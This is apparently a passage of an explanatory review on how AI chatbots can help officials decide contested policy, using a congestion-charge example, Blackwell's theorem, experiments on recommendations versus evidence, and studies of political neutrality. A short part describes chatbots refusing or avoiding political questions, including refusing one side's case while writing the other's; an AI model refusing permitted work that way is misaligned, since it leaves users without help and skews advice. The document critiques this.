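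An official may also work for an institution whose mandate settles some priorities. Weller and Barkett studied such a case using 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They compared the weights that the court and ten models gave to the facts of a case, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern, 0 no relation and −1 the opposite pattern. Without guidance, the models scored from −0.21 to 0.84. When they told the models how the court had weighed the facts in past cases, the lowest-scoring model, GPT-5.4-nano, rose to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from −0.06 to about 0.63. Models that already matched the court well improved little.

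A transit agency could try the same approach by giving the chatbot its statute and a summary of how it has decided past cases, not just its name. The agency should review those decisions first, because a model that followed them would also repeat any unfairness in them.

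## Which form of answer helps people decide

An answer can represent an official's perspective faithfully and still leave her unsure what to do. How much it helps depends on what it contains and how much of that she has the time and skill to use. The simplest case is an official who can use all of it.

### A reader with unlimited time

Suppose a chatbot writes a full report on the congestion charge and then condenses it into "introduce the charge, with rebates". A reader who has the report can condense it the same way and reach the same verdict, or she can choose differently if her priorities differ. If reading the report takes her no time or effort, the verdict can't be more useful to her than the report.

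The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. One source of information is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, perhaps with random noise added. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) writes the condition as

σ′(*d*′ | *s*) = Σ κ(*d*, *d*′) σ(*d* | *s*)

where *s* is the true state of the world, such as how much traffic a charge would remove. The term σ(*d* | *s*) is the probability of getting report *d* in that state, κ(*d*, *d*′) is the probability that report *d* becomes verdict *d*′, and the sum runs over all possible reports. Since κ doesn't depend on *s*, the verdict carries no information about the world that the report lacks. In the version of the theorem given in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), everyone who updates their beliefs correctly finds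 the original at least as useful as the garbled version, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they want. The reverse also holds. If all such people find one source at least as useful as another, the second is a garbling of the first.

The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give an equivalent condition, which is that the fuller source spreads a reader's possible beliefs more widely around the same average. Suppose the official starts out 50% sure that a charge would cut traffic. A full report would leave her 10%, 50% or 90% sure, with equal chance, and the chatbot recommends the charge if the report would leave her at least 50% sure. If she sees only the recommendation, a "yes" makes her 70% sure, the average of 50 and 90. If she wants to be 80% sure before she acts, the recommendation alone will never persuade her to introduce the charge, but the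 full report would a third of the time.

The theorem ranks some forms of answer. A reader who is told that three views have shares of 20, 50 and 30 percent can work out both the list of views and the most common one. A reported distribution is therefore at least as useful to an ideal reader as a list of views with the same reasons, or as a verdict that only repeats the most common view. But she can't work out the most common view from the list, or the list from the most common view, so neither the list nor the verdict is always better than the other. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) notes that many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. A verdict can also be more useful than a longer answer if it draws on something the longer answer leaves out, such as a traffic forecast.

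### The congestion charge in numbers

Readers can also disagree about what matters, even if they accept the same forecast. Let *w* be the weight a user puts on relieving congestion, and 1 − *w* the weight she puts on the burden to poorer drivers. Suppose the three options score as follows, on an invented scale:

full charge: 10*w* − 6(1 − *w*)

charge with rebates: 7*w* − 2(1 − *w*)

no charge: 0

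The full charge relieves more congestion than the charge with rebates (10 to 7) but burdens poorer drivers three times as much (6 to 2). The charge with rebates beats no charge when 9*w* − 2 is above zero, which happens when *w* is above 2/9. The full charge beats the charge with rebates when 16*w* − 6 is greater than 9*w* − 2, which happens when *w* is above 4/7.

Now suppose the chatbot has three kinds of user:

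| Weight on congestion (*w*) | Share of users | No charge | Charge with rebates | Full charge | Lost by choosing rebates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0 | −1.1 | −4.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 1.6 |

If every user chose the best option for her own weight, the average score would be 2.84. If the chatbot recommended rebates to everyone and they all chose them, the average would be 2.14, which is 0.70 points lower (0.2 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 1.6). Rebates are the best single recommendation, since recommending the full charge to everyone would put the average 1.48 points below 2.84.

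A fuller answer could recover the 0.70 points, but if working through it takes each user time and effort worth more than that, they are better off with the verdict. The verdict would also do better if more than about 42% of users gave up on the fuller answer and picked an option at random, even if reading took no time.

How much reading is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. An hour is well spent for an official whose decision affects thousands of drivers, but even a minute could be too long for a resident who asks out of curiosity and may lose nothing by following poor advice.

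The average also hides differences between users. Half of them lose nothing from the common recommendation, while the other half lose 1.1 or 1.6 points each. A user can't tell which half she is in unless the answer gives the weights behind it or, more simply, the two weights at which the best option changes.

A longer answer won't necessarily recover the loss. A list of views might include the true points that the full charge cuts more traffic and that rebates protect the poorest, but a user with *w* = 0.4 needs the size of each effect to work out which outweighs the other. Expert shares don't provide those sizes either, because 50 votes for rebates could come from experts whose priorities differ from hers.

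An answer from a named perspective could give each user the right option without making her do the calculations, provided it represents her priorities accurately. If it exaggerates them, it could be worse than the common verdict. Users with *w* = 0.4 care somewhat more about poorer drivers than about traffic. Suppose a model treated "puts poorer drivers first" as *w* = 0.1 and advised them against any charge. They would lose 1.6 points each, and since they are half of all users, the average loss would be 0.80 even if everyone else got ideal advice.

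### When leaving something out helps

Blackwell's theorem assumes that readers take in everything they are given. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) studies a reader for whom attention takes effort and who chooses how much of the available information to absorb. The adviser in this model only wants the reader to decide well. If there are two possible states of the world, the adviser should always disclose everything, because the information's only use is to tell the two apart. With three or more states, it may be better to withhold some information, since the reader might otherwise focus on a less relevant issue.

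In the congestion case, a chatbot might explain how rebates would work, how air quality might change and how cameras would read number plates. An official in a hurry could read about the cameras and skip the part on rebates. Leaving out the cameras might then improve her decision, but the chatbot would have to know which issue mattered most to her, and it could also mislead her by leaving things out.

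Lucau and Voicu connect advice from language models to an older dispute about how people decide with limited time and attention. Daniel Kahneman argued that people under these limits tend to use shortcuts that produce systematic errors. Gerd Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied that in uncertain environments, simple rules can outperform complex calculations. A chatbot could increase such errors by supplying a fluent shortcut, or reduce them by raising a consideration a legislator would have missed. Experiments are needed to determine which happens.

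### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that decision-support systems stop giving recommendations by default. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

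Miller objects to systems that recommend a single option because people tend either to follow wrong recommendations or to ignore right ones. Adding an explanation often doesn't help, because many people don't read it closely, and it usually gives reasons for the recommended option but not for the others. Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, can narrow down the options but leaves the choice to the user. The user picks an option to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it.

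In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). For the congestion charge, the official might select rebates and read that they protect the poorest drivers but cost money to run.

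This resembles a range of reasonable views, but the user tests a particular option instead of reading all of them. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did little better than those who fixated on their first idea, while those who did best settled on an early diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. If the same is true of policy, an official may learn more by making a provisional choice and asking what is wrong with it than by reading three balanced paragraphs.

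Miller recommends his approach for important, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A congestion charge fits that description well. He concedes that his approach will probably take more effort than a recommendation and that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. A more basic limitation for contested policy questions is that, by his own assessment, neither his approach nor any of the alternatives he compares it with helps determine what stakeholders value. An official with evidence that the full charge costs poorer drivers more would still have to decide how much that should count.

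Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, have since proposed a formal basis for such systems in computational argumentation. Several models with different sources and styles of reasoning would deliberate over the options together. The paper sets out a research agenda, so the evidence on whether the basic idea works comes from other studies.

### Two tests of Miller's proposal

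Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. A simple statistical model supplied the evidence. For each fact, the researchers calculated

weight of evidence = log [*P*(fact | price range) / *P*(fact | any other price range)]

A positive value is evidence for the price range, and a negative value is evidence against it. For example, if houses in the low range are twice as likely to be old as houses in the other two, an old house's age is evidence for a low price.

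Participants divided 100 points among the three price ranges according to how likely they thought each was. The Brier score measured their accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence for it | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
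| The same evidence without the prediction | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every price range | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

Participants who saw the evidence on all three price ranges made the best decisions, by a small but statistically significant margin. They took about 18 minutes, the same as the others. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing, and those who saw all the evidence relied on it more often. The evidence could still mislead them: for one house, it favoured a medium price and everyone in that group chose medium, but the actual price was high.

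Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, did not find the same benefit. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. Accurate estimates earned them a bonus of up to £6. He assigned them at random to five groups:

| Help provided | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
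|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The group that could request evidence, whose setup was closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Each person made four estimates, so the scores were noisy, and Kornowicz had chosen the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect. He could have missed a benefit as small as the one Le and colleagues found, although the averages show no sign of one.

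Kornowicz concluded that participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. In the on-request group, 63% opened both sides for all four individuals, usually within seconds of each other. When they described how they decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 in the group with no help. They may have relied on the system in place of some of their own thinking, even though it never gave them a recommendation.

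The accuracy of the models may explain part of the disagreement. Le and colleagues chose houses so that their model was wrong half the time, so following it led to mistakes unusually often. Kornowicz's model would have been right about 15 of the 20 people in his sample. Suppose the participants in the house-price study had agreed and disagreed with the model at the same rates however accurate it was. With a model that was right half the time, those who saw its recommendation would follow a wrong prediction or reject a right one in 46% of cases, compared with 39% for those who saw all the evidence. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 23% and 27%. The two error rates would be equal at an accuracy of about 76%, close to that of Kornowicz's model.

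This is only a rough calculation, since people would probably trust a better model more, but it agrees with earlier research. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI systems that recommended an option, analysed the alternatives or played devil's advocate, and found that analysis may be preferable to a recommendation when the system performs poorly. A user who knew how often a chatbot's traffic forecasts were right could use such results to choose a form of answer, but there is no accuracy rate for its verdicts on whether a charge is fair.

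### Effects on the way people decide

Two groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some received a recommendation, either alone or with additional material, and some explored evidence without a recommendation. The help came from answers GPT-4 wrote in advance, 70% of which were correct.

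Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the amount of evidence people required before saying "yes" did. The researchers measured this threshold as

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *H* is how often people spotted a theme that was there, *F* is how often they reported one that wasn't, and *Z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A higher *c* means that people demand more evidence. All three groups that saw recommendations had lower thresholds than people without help, by 0.19 to 0.34. The threshold of the evidence-only group was not significantly different. Participants who knew more about the task were just as susceptible to the shift.

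For an official, the equivalent would be accepting weaker evidence that a charge works because a chatbot had recommended one. A lower threshold isn't always worse, though. The estimated threshold without help was 1.16, which means that people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and a push may have helped some of them. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

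People seem more willing to use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessed claims using an AI system's predictions and could open the source documents on the same screen. About two-thirds opened all of them. When participants used the documents, they relied less on the system's advice and felt more confident in their decisions. These differences may partly reflect which claims people chose to check.

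In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a decision with no single right answer. They asked 21 people, most with investing experience, to build a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old from 31 investment funds. Each participant used two assistants based on a language model. One recommended funds, while the other asked participants to write down their plan and reasons, then inserted comments into the text.

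| | Assistant that recommended | Assistant that commented |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Felt confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Were satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

With the recommending assistant, 45% of trades came directly from its recommendations. With the commenting assistant, 23% of trades departed from the participant's original plan. One participant said he had followed the recommendations "without thinking too much about it", but another found them more work because he wanted to check every point. Participants diversified slightly more across countries with the commenting assistant and slightly more across sectors with the recommending one. These differences are suggestive at best, because the study had 21 participants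 and no significance tests. Satisfaction also depended partly on made-up fund prices.

Experts may want an answer that shows them which evidence to check. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a hospital team in Norway that was testing a system to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The clinicians wanted to know which parts of a video had raised the predicted risk, so that they could watch those parts again and judge for themselves. The developers had expected them to ask how the system worked. For one infant, the system gave a risk of 76% after the clinicians had concluded that the risk was low. One of them asked, "what did I miss?", watched the video again and carried out a further assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the condition but decided to monitor the child more closely.

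The study covered only nine infants and three clinicians, so it can't show whether the clinicians' decisions improved. It does suggest that a verdict is more useful to an expert when it is linked to evidence she already knows how to judge. A transport planner who reads that a charge will cut traffic by 15% could check which roads and hours account for the drop. But none of these experiments tested officials deciding on a policy.

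### Measuring a decision without an answer key

Unlike house prices, incomes and word puzzles, contested policy questions have no correct answers, though Le and colleagues concede that judging house prices is somewhat subjective. When an official decides on a congestion charge, researchers can score her factual predictions, but they need another way to judge her choice.

Users' approval of an answer, including a balanced one, is a poor measure of whether it helped them decide. Miller reports that in one study, the designs that best stopped people from following bad recommendations were also the ones they liked least. Three other measures seem more promising, though each has weaknesses.

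One is whether the choice fits the user's stated values. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, measured this for voting advice. They took 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and gave Gemini 3 Flash their positions on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to them. Gemini then told each of them which party to vote for. The researchers scored the fit between a voter and a party as

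fit = −Σ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ|

where *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i* from 1 to 11, *z*ᵢ is the party's position according to experts, and *w*ᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter from 1 to 5. A perfect fit scores 0. A two-point disagreement on an issue of importance 5 lowers the score by 10.

For just over half of the voters, the party Gemini recommended was a better fit than the one they had chosen. For about a third it was the same party, and for about 12% it was a worse fit. The average gain was 7.84, equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer on an issue of the highest importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most. This matters for choosing a form of answer because the least interested voters are probably also the least likely to work through a long comparison of party positions.

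Yet for 32% of voters, another party would have fitted better than the one Gemini named. Gemini also recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 19% under the researchers' formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to 2% instead of 5%. A good average fit can hide this kind of skew. By definition, the formula would have recommended the best-scoring party to every voter, and anyone could check its calculations.

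The measure also assumes that the three issues capture what voters want. Someone who preferred a party for its leader or its record would count as having chosen badly. The same could happen to an official who rejects the full charge because the city promised residents a referendum first, since *w* doesn't include that reason.

For the congestion charge, a researcher could test fit by asking a chatbot the same question with different stated weights. The chatbot should advise against any charge at *w* = 0.1, recommend rebates at 0.4 and recommend the full charge at 0.8. In medicine, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) similarly examines how language models respond when patients state their preferences. The researcher should count points lost as well as wrong answers. At *w* = 0.6 the full charge beats rebates by only 0.2 points, so choosing rebates there is a much smaller error than choosing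 them at 0.8.

Another measure is whether people keep their choice after further reflection. Researchers could ask officials to choose an option, give them the best arguments for the alternatives, and ask again a week later. In the running example, a user with *w* = 0.8 who had accepted the verdict for rebates would switch to the full charge once she had compared the effects, while a user with the same *w* who had used the fuller answer well the first time would have no reason to switch.

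Some people would change their minds anyway, as annotators sometimes do, so the experiment would need a control group that answered twice without reading anything new. It should also count changes of mind caused by new facts separately, since an official who drops the charge because the bus budget has been cut is responding sensibly. Measuring only stability can also favor stubbornness, because someone who never considers the other side will have a very stable opinion.

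Testing whether the official knows the strongest objection to her choice would help to catch that. If she chose rebates, she should be able to explain why supporters of the full charge think a rebate scheme would cost too much to run, and why a night-shift worker who earns slightly too much to qualify might oppose it. People who hold those views could judge whether she had stated them well. An answer that sets out the range of views gives her an advantage because it contains the objections, so she should take the test some days later, without the answer in front of her. Even then, she might recite an objection that played no part in her decision. Researchers could check by changing a fact the objection depends on, such as the cost of running the rebates, and asking whether she would still make the same choice.

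## What counts as a politically neutral answer

Congestion charges divide voters as well as experts, so an official who uses a chatbot's advice may have to show that it didn't take a political side. Some people check the advice for slant, and others check whether it covers the range of views. A newer approach is to measure whether people on opposing sides approve of an answer equally. An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and some researchers think full neutrality can't be achieved.

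### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no AI system can achieve it, for both philosophical and technical reasons.

Fisher and colleagues start by observing that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so anyone who adopts it has already taken a position. This is true, but a chatbot committed to civil debate can still treat all three options for the congestion charge alike, because supporters and opponents can both accept civil debate. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a similar reply, that some narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

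They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are also a position. This is a good objection to a single recommendation. Half of the 100 experts want something other than "Introduce the charge, with rebates", even though it looks like a compromise. The objection is weaker against an answer that describes all three options, because describing them doesn't require taking a position on the spectrum. The writer still has to choose an order, a length and a wording for each view, and any of these choices could favour one view.

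On their account, saying nothing isn't neutral either, because inaction favours the stronger side. If a chatbot refuses to discuss the charge, a city without one may stay that way, which suits the opponents. But on this view, leaving an outcome alone counts as favouring it, which is plausible for a government that could have stopped an injustice and less plausible for a chatbot that is one of many sources an official could consult.

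Their last philosophical point is that nobody can fully predict an answer's consequences or know the intentions behind it, so nobody can confirm that it was neutral in either respect. This shows that perfect neutrality can't be verified, but it doesn't show that it can't exist. Researchers can still measure other things, such as how readers on each side react.

The technical reasons concern how developers build models. Training data and human raters have biases, and some developers introduce bias on purpose. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a biased answer. These problems are serious, but Fisher and colleagues describe the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research challenge, so it may still be possible.

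The argument shows that no answer can be neutral in every sense and towards everyone. It doesn't show that all answers are equally partisan, and Fisher and colleagues don't claim that they are. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and suggest ways to make answers more neutral.

They also doubt that everyone wants neutrality. Neutrality respects people's right to make up their own minds, and it suits a product that serves a broad public. But many people prefer a model that shares their opinions, and some would see enforced neutrality as censorship. If one side of a dispute has worse information, giving both sides equal space could make an answer less accurate.

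### Eight ways to get closer

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques and rate each one on five criteria. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

| Technique | What it involves | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
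| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | Labelling an answer's bias | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring the user's own leaning | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | Publishing what is known about a model's leanings | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
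| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different leanings | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Reasonable pluralism is another name for presenting the range of reasonable views. Fisher and colleagues rate it well for fairness and user control, but warn that long answers can overwhelm readers and that a model may add irrelevant material for the sake of completeness. Treating views equally can also create false balance. Reporting how many people hold each view might partly correct this, but none of the eight techniques includes it.

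A single recommendation can count as output transparency if it comes with a label, such as "This advice gives more weight to low-income drivers than to traffic". The label helps the official interpret the advice but doesn't remove the bias. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. A reliable label is also hard to produce. Fisher and colleagues know of no classifier designed to detect political bias, and they warn that a model asked to analyse its own bias could amplify it.

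It is harder to say whether answers from a chosen perspective are neutral. Under reflective neutrality, the model also answers from a particular point of view, but it adopts the user's own, whether or not she asked for it. If a left-wing official and a right-wing official ask the same question about the charge, reflective neutrality therefore requires different answers, while uniform neutrality requires the same one. A developer can't follow both principles, and reflective neutrality is neutral only in a very loose sense. Letting users name a perspective largely avoids the conflict, because the model can give the night-shift workers' view in the same words to anyone who requests it.

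Uniform neutrality isn't enough by itself, because a chatbot that told every official to adopt the full charge would satisfy it. Refusal has a similar weakness. Each refusal may seem impartial even when the pattern of refusals favors one side, as it does when a chatbot writes the case for a charge but refuses to write the case against one.

Choosing among many models helps only if the models differ, and Fisher and colleagues say that most current ones lean liberal.

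The researchers put 150 political opinion questions, each in 20 wordings, to several models to find out which techniques the models already use. GPT-4o presented more than one view 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek R1 took a side without labelling the answer as one-sided in about 21% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69% of the time on statements taken from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate for these. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and its labels agreed with human checks on a small sample only 75% of the time. The larger differences are probably real, but these models are now old.

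### Slant and coverage

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measure slant by asking people to compare models' answers to political questions and judge whether the answers favour Democrats or Republicans. They use these judgements to give each model a score, where zero means no perceived slant and negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats.

Perceived neutrality matters in politics because a council member who thinks an official's chatbot is partisan may dismiss its advice. Hall reports in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, published by Free Systems, that Democrats liked left-wing answers more than right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers the most. Hall discloses that he receives consulting income from Meta, which makes AI models.

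An answer can have a low slant score without being useful. "The effects of congestion charges depend on local conditions" has no slant, mainly because it lacks content. It would also score zero for coverage, because it includes none of the three camps' views.

Covering more views can even make an answer look more slanted. Suppose a chatbot gives one paragraph each to not charging drivers, charging them with rebates and charging them in full. It covers every option, but two of the three paragraphs favour a charge, so a reader who opposes any charge could reasonably complain that the answer is slanted against her.

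Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared OvertonBench's coverage scores with the slant scores of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Across the seven models and 15 questions that both studies used, models with higher coverage tended to be more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). All seven models leaned towards Democrats.

Seven models are far too few to establish a relationship. If they were a random sample of models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or moderately positive. Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time, is −0.24. This implies that the model with higher coverage was more slanted in 13 of the 21 pairs and less slanted in the other eight. The result does show that the two measures can rank models differently, so a good score for coverage does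 not guarantee a good score for slant.

The slant measure reduces politics to two parties, although a conservative commuter and a left-wing campaigner for poorer drivers might both oppose a congestion charge. Under the coverage measure, adding a view can only raise an answer's score, even if it makes the answer harder to read or annoys everyone who doesn't hold that view.

### Equal approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes those reactions into account. It proposes that a neutral answer is one that gets as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal.

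Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval that the two sides give to answer *y* to question *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, for *y* on the frontier

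Suppose supporters and opponents of a congestion charge gave four answers these invented scores:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss the charge | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recommends the charge | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Recommends no charge | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Presents both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it isn't on the frontier, because both sides prefer the answer that presents both cases. That answer has the smallest gap of the other three, so it is the neutral one. Without the frontier requirement, an answer could count as neutral just because it disappointed both sides equally.

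The rule can pick the worse answer when there are few available. If one answer scores 0.60 with one side and 0.62 with the other, and a second scores 0.75 and 0.61, the rule picks the first, even though the second pleases one side much more and the other only slightly less. A rule that maximised the lower of the two scores would pick the second. Stray and colleagues tried that rule and one based on ratios, and got similar results on their data.

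They tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and carbon taxes. For each issue they chose a survey question that defined the two sides, such as whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases. They also collected ten questions per issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, that ranged from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. One asked why so many people are against taxing the wealthy.

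Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were default answers, from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer. It made the balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, then adding an opening and a closing that acknowledged the trade-offs without taking a side. The supporters' case came first in half of the balanced answers.

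The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States, aiming for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with "neither agree nor disagree" at 0.5.

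The table shows average approval across the 20 issues. The last column gives the percentage of issues on which each kind of answer was the neutral one under the rule above.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Neutral answer (% of issues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 |
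| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60 |

On each side, approval was only six points lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side, a drop of less than 10%. On average, readers found balanced answers about as fair as answers that agreed with them, with a difference of at most 2%. People who disagree about a policy can therefore largely agree on what a good answer looks like. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

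The fairest comparison is between GPT-5.4's default and balanced answers, since the same model wrote both. The balanced answers gained eight points with conservatives and lost only three with liberals, whom the defaults had favoured, so the change in instructions removed almost all of the model's lean. Some of the balanced answers' advantage may come from extra help, because GPT-5.4 wrote them from two complete arguments and followed a fixed four-paragraph plan. No other model wrote balanced answers, so Claude or Gemini might do better or worse with the same instructions.

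A model can also look neutral on average but lean left or right on individual issues. Grok's default answers had almost no gap between the sides overall, but they leaned liberal on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and conservative on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. They were also on the frontier for only 5% of issues, compared with 85% for balanced answers, so another kind of answer nearly always did at least as well with both sides and better with one. A city that asks mostly about taxes and transport should look at the results for those subjects rather than a model's overall score.

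Even so, the results for individual issues are uncertain. Each kind of answer got about 186 ratings per issue for each statement, or 93 from each side if the sides were the same size. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error on the gap between the sides would be about 0.09 for one issue and 0.02 for all 20 combined. Claude's average gap of 0.06 is therefore probably real, but chance could easily change which answer counts as neutral on any one issue.

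Some readers objected to balance itself. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of one that took their side. On cutting police budgets, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." These readers were a minority, since only 4% of the balanced answers got very low ratings overall, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones.

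Answers to politically charged questions were also less popular than answers to neutral ones. This matters because real users often ask loaded questions, such as why the city wants to punish people for driving to work. However, the participants were rating answers to someone else's question. People who had asked the question themselves might care more about getting a direct answer and less about hearing the other side.

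### What approval doesn't measure

The study measured approval and didn't ask participants to make any decisions, so it can't show that balanced answers lead to better decisions. Approval was correlated with trust and with willingness to use the model again, so developers have good reason to care about it.

A model that aims for equal approval could also learn to leave out inconvenient facts. For example, mentioning that New York's charge made little difference to the city's air might lower a chatbot's approval among supporters of a charge, and leaving it out might bring the two sides' scores closer together. Stray and colleagues expect the opposite, because people on each side should object to misleading arguments from the other. They may be right if readers know enough to notice what is missing. The study tested disputes about values but not disputes about facts.

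They write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people. They reject defining a neutral AI system as one that never changes anyone's mind on politics, because such a system would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's view.

Dividing people into two sides can also hide disagreement within a side. In the running example, experts who want rebates and experts who want a full charge would both count as supporters. An answer could win approval from both supporters and opponents without mentioning rebates, which half the experts want.

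The definition can include more sides, but somebody has to decide which ones. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that divides a population into *k* positions and guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. Among the 100 residents in the earlier poll, 45 wanted no charge, 30 wanted rebates, 20 wanted to charge only outsiders and 5 wanted the full charge. With *k* = 3, a group needs 34 people, so only the residents who want no charge are guaranteed representation. With *k* = 5, it needs 20, so every group qualifies except the supporters of the full charge. The choice of *k* therefore affects which views are guaranteed representation, much like the cut-off for a reasonable view.

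Once a group counts as a side, its approval matters as much as a much larger group's. Stray and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that equal weight helps small groups, which often have less power. They accept that equal treatment can preserve existing inequalities and that other weights may sometimes be better. For expert advice, equal weight also risks false balance, unless the AI system says how many experts are on each side.

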